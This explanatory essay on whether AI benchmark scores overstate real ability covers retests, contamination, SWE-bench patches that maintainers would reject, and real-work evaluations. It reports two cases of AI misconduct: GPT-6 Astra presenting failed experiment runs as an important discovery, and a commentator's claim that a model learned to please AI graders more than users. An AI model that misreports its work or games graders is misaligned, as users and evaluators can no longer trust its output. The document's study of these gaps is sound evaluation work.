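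Replacing fixed rules with a model can still be an improvement. Since June 2026, Arena has also run a leaderboard for agents, which includes a measure of how reliably they use a computer's command line. The measure's original rules sometimes counted a search that found nothing as an error and missed errors hidden by longer commands. In October, Arena replaced these rules with a model that judges which commands failed, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Many models' scores shifted, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the judge, because Arena changed the formula at the same time to give agents credit for making no mistakes.

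Auditors can depend less on any one model by asking it for evidence that others can run. The model can support a claim that a test is too strict with a correct patch that the test rejects, or a claim that it is too lenient with a wrong patch that passes. An engineer then has to judge one patch instead of the model's whole argument.

People should also check some of the tasks that the model did not flag. Suppose engineers reviewed a random 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and found ten broken. About 45 of the 445 would then probably be broken, and the engineers' estimate of the share of broken tasks in the whole benchmark would rise from 34% to 40%. If five engineers looked at each task, the check would take 500 reviews, roughly a third of the number OpenAI's engineers had already done.

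## Whether gains carry over to new tasks and real work

A benchmark can overstate ability even when auditors find no broken tasks or leaked answers, because developers may have spent years fitting their systems to it. To check for this, researchers write new tasks of the same kind and run the same systems on them. They then look at whether scores fell, whether the ranking changed and whether overfitting caused any drop. These three questions can have different answers, as they did in a well-known retest in image recognition.

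### Rebuilding old tests

For almost ten years, researchers had compared image-recognition programs on the same test images from two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new tests by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and roughly the same years as the originals, and hired workers on the same online platform to check the labels. For CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 images.

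Every program did worse on the new images. These are some of the results:

| Test | Program | Old images | New images | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
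| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

ImageNet scores dropped by 11 to 14 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress, but the rankings hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues divide each drop into three parts. The first is overfitting, meaning that a program does better on the old test images than on other images from the same source. The second is any systematic difference between the old and new collections, such as harder images in the new one. The third is chance in the choice of new images, which can explain only about one point either way on a test of 10,000.

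To tell whether scores fell on the new tests because of overfitting or because the new images were harder, the researchers compared older and newer programs. The designers of newer programs had had longer to adjust to the old images, so overfitting should have made those programs' scores fall more, but their scores fell less. Each extra point a program scored on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test.

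Percentages exaggerate this pattern near the top of the scale. The best CIFAR-10 program's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features program's error rate less than doubled. A fairer comparison converts each accuracy to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On that scale both programs fell by 0.45, as expected if the new images were harder by the same amount for every program.

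Recht and colleagues also recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the pictures they had collected. Slightly harder images therefore explain the drop in scores better than overfitting does, although this method can't detect overfitting that affected all the programs equally.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final scores from more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In practice, then, repeated use of a test has often distorted scores much less than it could in the worst theoretical cases.

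With language models, contamination is a more serious worry. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) looked for it in results on GSM8k, OpenAI's public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write similar problems without help from language models, then had other people solve each one without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 draft problems, 1,419 passed that check, and 1,205 made it into the final set, GSM1k.

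Zhang and colleagues took more care than most to show that the new test was no harder than GSM8k. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Others, asked to pick the one new problem out of five, succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

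Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drops affected whole model families, notably Phi and Mistral, while the leading Claude, GPT and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Uneven drops can change a ranking. If a model leads a rival by five points on the old test, but drops eight points on the new one while the rival drops none, it will rank below that rival.

Overfitting was probably part of the cause this time. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops (rank correlation 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. But these models could still do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

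The good result for leading models is limited reassurance because some already scored above 95% on GSM8k. A model that can solve 95% of new problems can't gain more than five points by memorising the old ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models learn to reason well enough that contamination stops mattering. That may be true of arithmetic, but it is less safe to assume for a benchmark where the best model solves a third of the tasks without help.

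### Training on the test deliberately

Contamination is usually accidental and partial. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case by training small language models, with at most 220 million parameters, directly on the test questions of HELM-lite. HELM-lite is a public collection of ten benchmarks covering subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. In one version of the experiment, they trained on nine of the benchmarks and left out the tenth.

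A 69-million-parameter version of the model BART then beat the best model on the public leaderboard on all nine benchmarks. For example, it scored 88.5% on MMLU, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it scored 0% on OpenBookQA, the benchmark left out of its training, compared with Claude's 97.2%. When Hasan and colleagues left out each benchmark in turn, the model averaged 6.8% on the missing one. When they trained it only on MMLU, it scored 89.7% there and less than 3% on each of the others.

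The score of zero probably understates the model's ability. OpenBookQA has four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25%, and the model was probably writing its answers in the wrong format. But a model this small has very little general ability, and nothing it had memorised could help.

An average over all ten benchmarks would have hidden the failure. Even including the zero, BART averaged 83.7%, compared with 76.7% for the best leaderboard scores on each benchmark, whichever model achieved them. Adding environments to a composite index therefore gives little protection if developers can train on most of them. Publishing the score on held-out benchmarks separately would help more.

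Hasan and colleagues describe this as a worst case and leave open how larger models would behave. A large model trained on the same nine tests would presumably keep its ability on the tenth. Its score there would then look normal, making the inflation on the other nine much harder to notice than if it had scored zero.

### New tasks for agents

Matched retests are harder to build for agents, because every task needs an environment and a verifier as well as a question. A new benchmark is not a substitute, because its difficulty may also differ. Leading models at first did far worse on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but SWE-Bench Pro is harder by design, so the drop alone can't show how much of the older score came from contamination.

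Epoch AI came closer to a proper retest with a video game. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, players build a deck of cards and fight their way up a tower. The game is nearly a decade old, so the web is full of advice about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of attempts at the basic difficulty in six months. To see how much of this was prior knowledge, Epoch AI's researchers also had models play the sequel, released in 2026.

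At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its attempts at the original game and 35% at the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra was better at the unfamiliar game. Top human players win an estimated 85% of attempts at the original and 95% at the sequel, so their odds of winning are about 3.4 times as high at the sequel. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won about 41% of its attempts. The six-point shortfall may mean that knowledge of the original helped Astra slightly there, but the human figures are too rough for such a small gap to be strong evidence. Most of Astra's skill seems to have carried over, at least to a game that shares a lot with its predecessor.

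Models did far worse with programming languages that hardly anybody uses. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. The best models solved all the problems in Python and JavaScript. One of the esoteric languages has only eight commands, and in another, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub has at least 340 times as many public projects in Python as in any of the esoteric languages.

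The models received full documentation for each language. The best result came from GPT-5.4, which solved nine of the 80 problems (11.2%) after up to five rounds of correcting its own errors. No model solved any problems in the language made of blank characters. Showing the models three worked examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

Using the same problems in every language rules out the possibility that the models failed to understand the problems. But Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that these languages are difficult by design as well as unfamiliar. An experienced Python programmer with only the manual would also struggle to write a sorting program in one of them. Testing models in a newly invented language as convenient as Python would separate the two causes, because failures there would be due to unfamiliarity. The results show that a perfect score in Python doesn't predict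 a model's performance in every language. But most people who hire a programmer want Python, and the results don't show that Python scores are inflated.

### Patches that pass the tests

Researchers can also keep the tasks and change the grader. SWE-bench counts a patch as correct if it passes the tests, but in a real project a maintainer has to accept the patch before it becomes part of the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a test of how far these two standards differ. (PRs are pull requests, or proposed changes, and merging means accepting them.)

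METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, pytest and Sphinx, three of the projects in SWE-bench. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes and did not tell the maintainers who had written each one.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. Reviewers evidently differ or change their minds, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

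Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 34.9 points, so nearly a third of it came from strictness or inconsistency that also affected human work. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment itself. With 47 repairs, the 68% has a standard error of nearly 7 points. If the true figure were 75%, the model in the example would have an adjusted rate of 45%, and if it were 61%, the rate would be 56%. An error of that size could change the gap by several points but could hardly eliminate it.

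The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, or broke other code. The tests had missed these faults, so the benchmark score was too high. Other patches worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. These problems matter to maintainers, but SWE-bench was never presented as a measure of them. GPT-5 had noticeably more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

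METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no comments, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments on a first attempt and tries again. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. In the agents' favor, the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which a real project would often require.

METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These figures are too uncertain to show whether the test score exaggerates the pace of progress as well as its level.

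### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. People compare the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, or six projects. Of the failures, 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

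In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort scored 41.3%, or 99 of 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The standard error of these scores is about 3 points, so chance can't plausibly explain either the rise over the year or Fable 5.2's lead. This is some of the best evidence that agents have improved at work people pay for.

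Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Mantell and Stewart report that six models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with no human help. The models got about the same background information as a new employee would, along with their own workspace and Google account. The grading rubric listed what Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

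*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises results from October 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the rubric on average. Both still failed, because Epoch AI would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have passed this work.

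A month later, Epoch AI published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

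The 17-point gap was measured on few tasks. If there were again 11, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 7.5 points. The gap would probably be real, but its true size could easily be 5 points or 30.

In October, Fable 5.1 had an index value of 166 and GPT-6 Astra had 169. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 then reached 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra was at about the same level. Both companies' models therefore gained on the index between the two rounds, but on Epoch AI's own tasks, Anthropic's score rose by 17 points and OpenAI's did not rise. This comparison assumes that Epoch AI used the same tasks and grading standards in both rounds.

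### What could cause the gaps

A model can do worse on real work than on a benchmark even if its benchmark scores aren't inflated. The simplest explanation is that the two tests require different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index and three points behind on its software index. Being better at math doesn't help much with designing a chart. Two models can have the same average score and still differ widely on a particular kind of work, without either having gamed the tests.

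New benchmarks of professional work show the same unevenness. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of agents in fields such as chip design, law and biology, on which the best model at first scored 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison on the same 206-task benchmark, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but described it as bad at software engineering. The low scores reflect the choice of very hard tasks, so they are not evidence that the same models' higher scores elsewhere are false.

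A stricter scoring standard can by itself produce a large gap between scores. Suppose a job has ten requirements, and an agent meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. A rubric that gives partial credit would score the agent at 82%, but only 14% of its jobs would meet all ten. Epoch AI's rubric gives partial credit, while the Remote Labor Index scores each whole project as accepted or rejected, so the same agent can look much closer to ready on Epoch AI's rubric.

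The same arithmetic helps explain why the Remote Labor Index rose so quickly. In this example, an agent would complete 2.5% of jobs if it met each requirement 69% of the time, and 41.3% if it met each requirement about 92% of the time. Fairly steady improvement on individual requirements can therefore produce a sudden rise in finished jobs. The rise is still real, since clients pay for finished work, but the completion rate gives little indication of how close an agent came to finishing the other jobs.

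Missing context can make an agent look worse than it is, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-Bench Pro. An agent that receives only an unclear bug report may write a reasonable patch that the maintainers don't want. Missing context is a less convincing explanation of the Epoch AI results, because those models got the background information a new employee would get. But a new employee can also ask questions and learn from the first few corrections, which the models had no chance to do.

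Some models may also have learned to satisfy graders better than they satisfy users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly but often misjudges what the user wanted. If he is right, people grading its work by hand would give it lower marks than its benchmark results predict, as happened at Epoch AI. But this is a commentator's impression of one model, and a difference in skills would produce the same pattern.

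Studies that changed one thing at a time can best identify a cause. Zhang and colleagues kept the grading method and matched the problems' difficulty, so an unusually large drop for one model points to overfitting. METR kept the tasks and patches and changed only the grader, so the gap it found must come from differences between what tests check and what maintainers look for. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's study are good measures of whether an agent can do the work. But they differ from ordinary benchmarks in tasks, grading and context all at once, so they are poor measures of how much any benchmark overstates that ability.

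Epoch AI could learn more from its existing results with fairly little extra effort. It could have a model grade the same work with the same rubric. If the gap between the grading model's marks and the human marks were larger for GPT-6.2 Astra than for Fable 5.2, that would support Mowshowitz's explanation. Epoch AI could then return the work to the models with the comments a new employee would usually get, and grade the second attempts to see how much of the shortfall came from missing context.

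### Evidence of real progress

Models improved even in the studies that found the largest gaps. In METR's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more patches that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The next model, Claude Opus 4, hardly raised the acceptance rate, but many of its failures were less serious. Where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches had failed the tests, Opus 4's often worked and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. A maintainer willing to tidy up a patch would have noticed progress that the acceptance rate didn't reflect.

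Epoch AI dropped one task from its study because the task had become too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with more tasks. An agent that meets two thirds of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes, so the economic benefit may stay small until the agent meets all of a task's requirements, and then grow quickly.

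METR has also begun to measure whether better models help people finish work sooner. In its earlier experiment on programmers, participants held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active work.

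People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Randomisation makes it likely that the model caused the difference. However, the result covers only one task, which can be graded by timing. It also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either would help someone who had been working without AI.

Progress may well be slower on work that is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks that required judgement. Even real gains on easily graded benchmarks can therefore be a poor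 guide to progress on the rest of a job.

Measuring the remaining gaps also takes more work as agents improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Once agents can pass most tests that a program can grade, evaluators need longer tasks and skilled people to judge the results. METR's four maintainers could review hundreds of short patches (the human-written versions averaged about 17 changed lines), but reviewing hundreds of week-long projects would take a much larger team.
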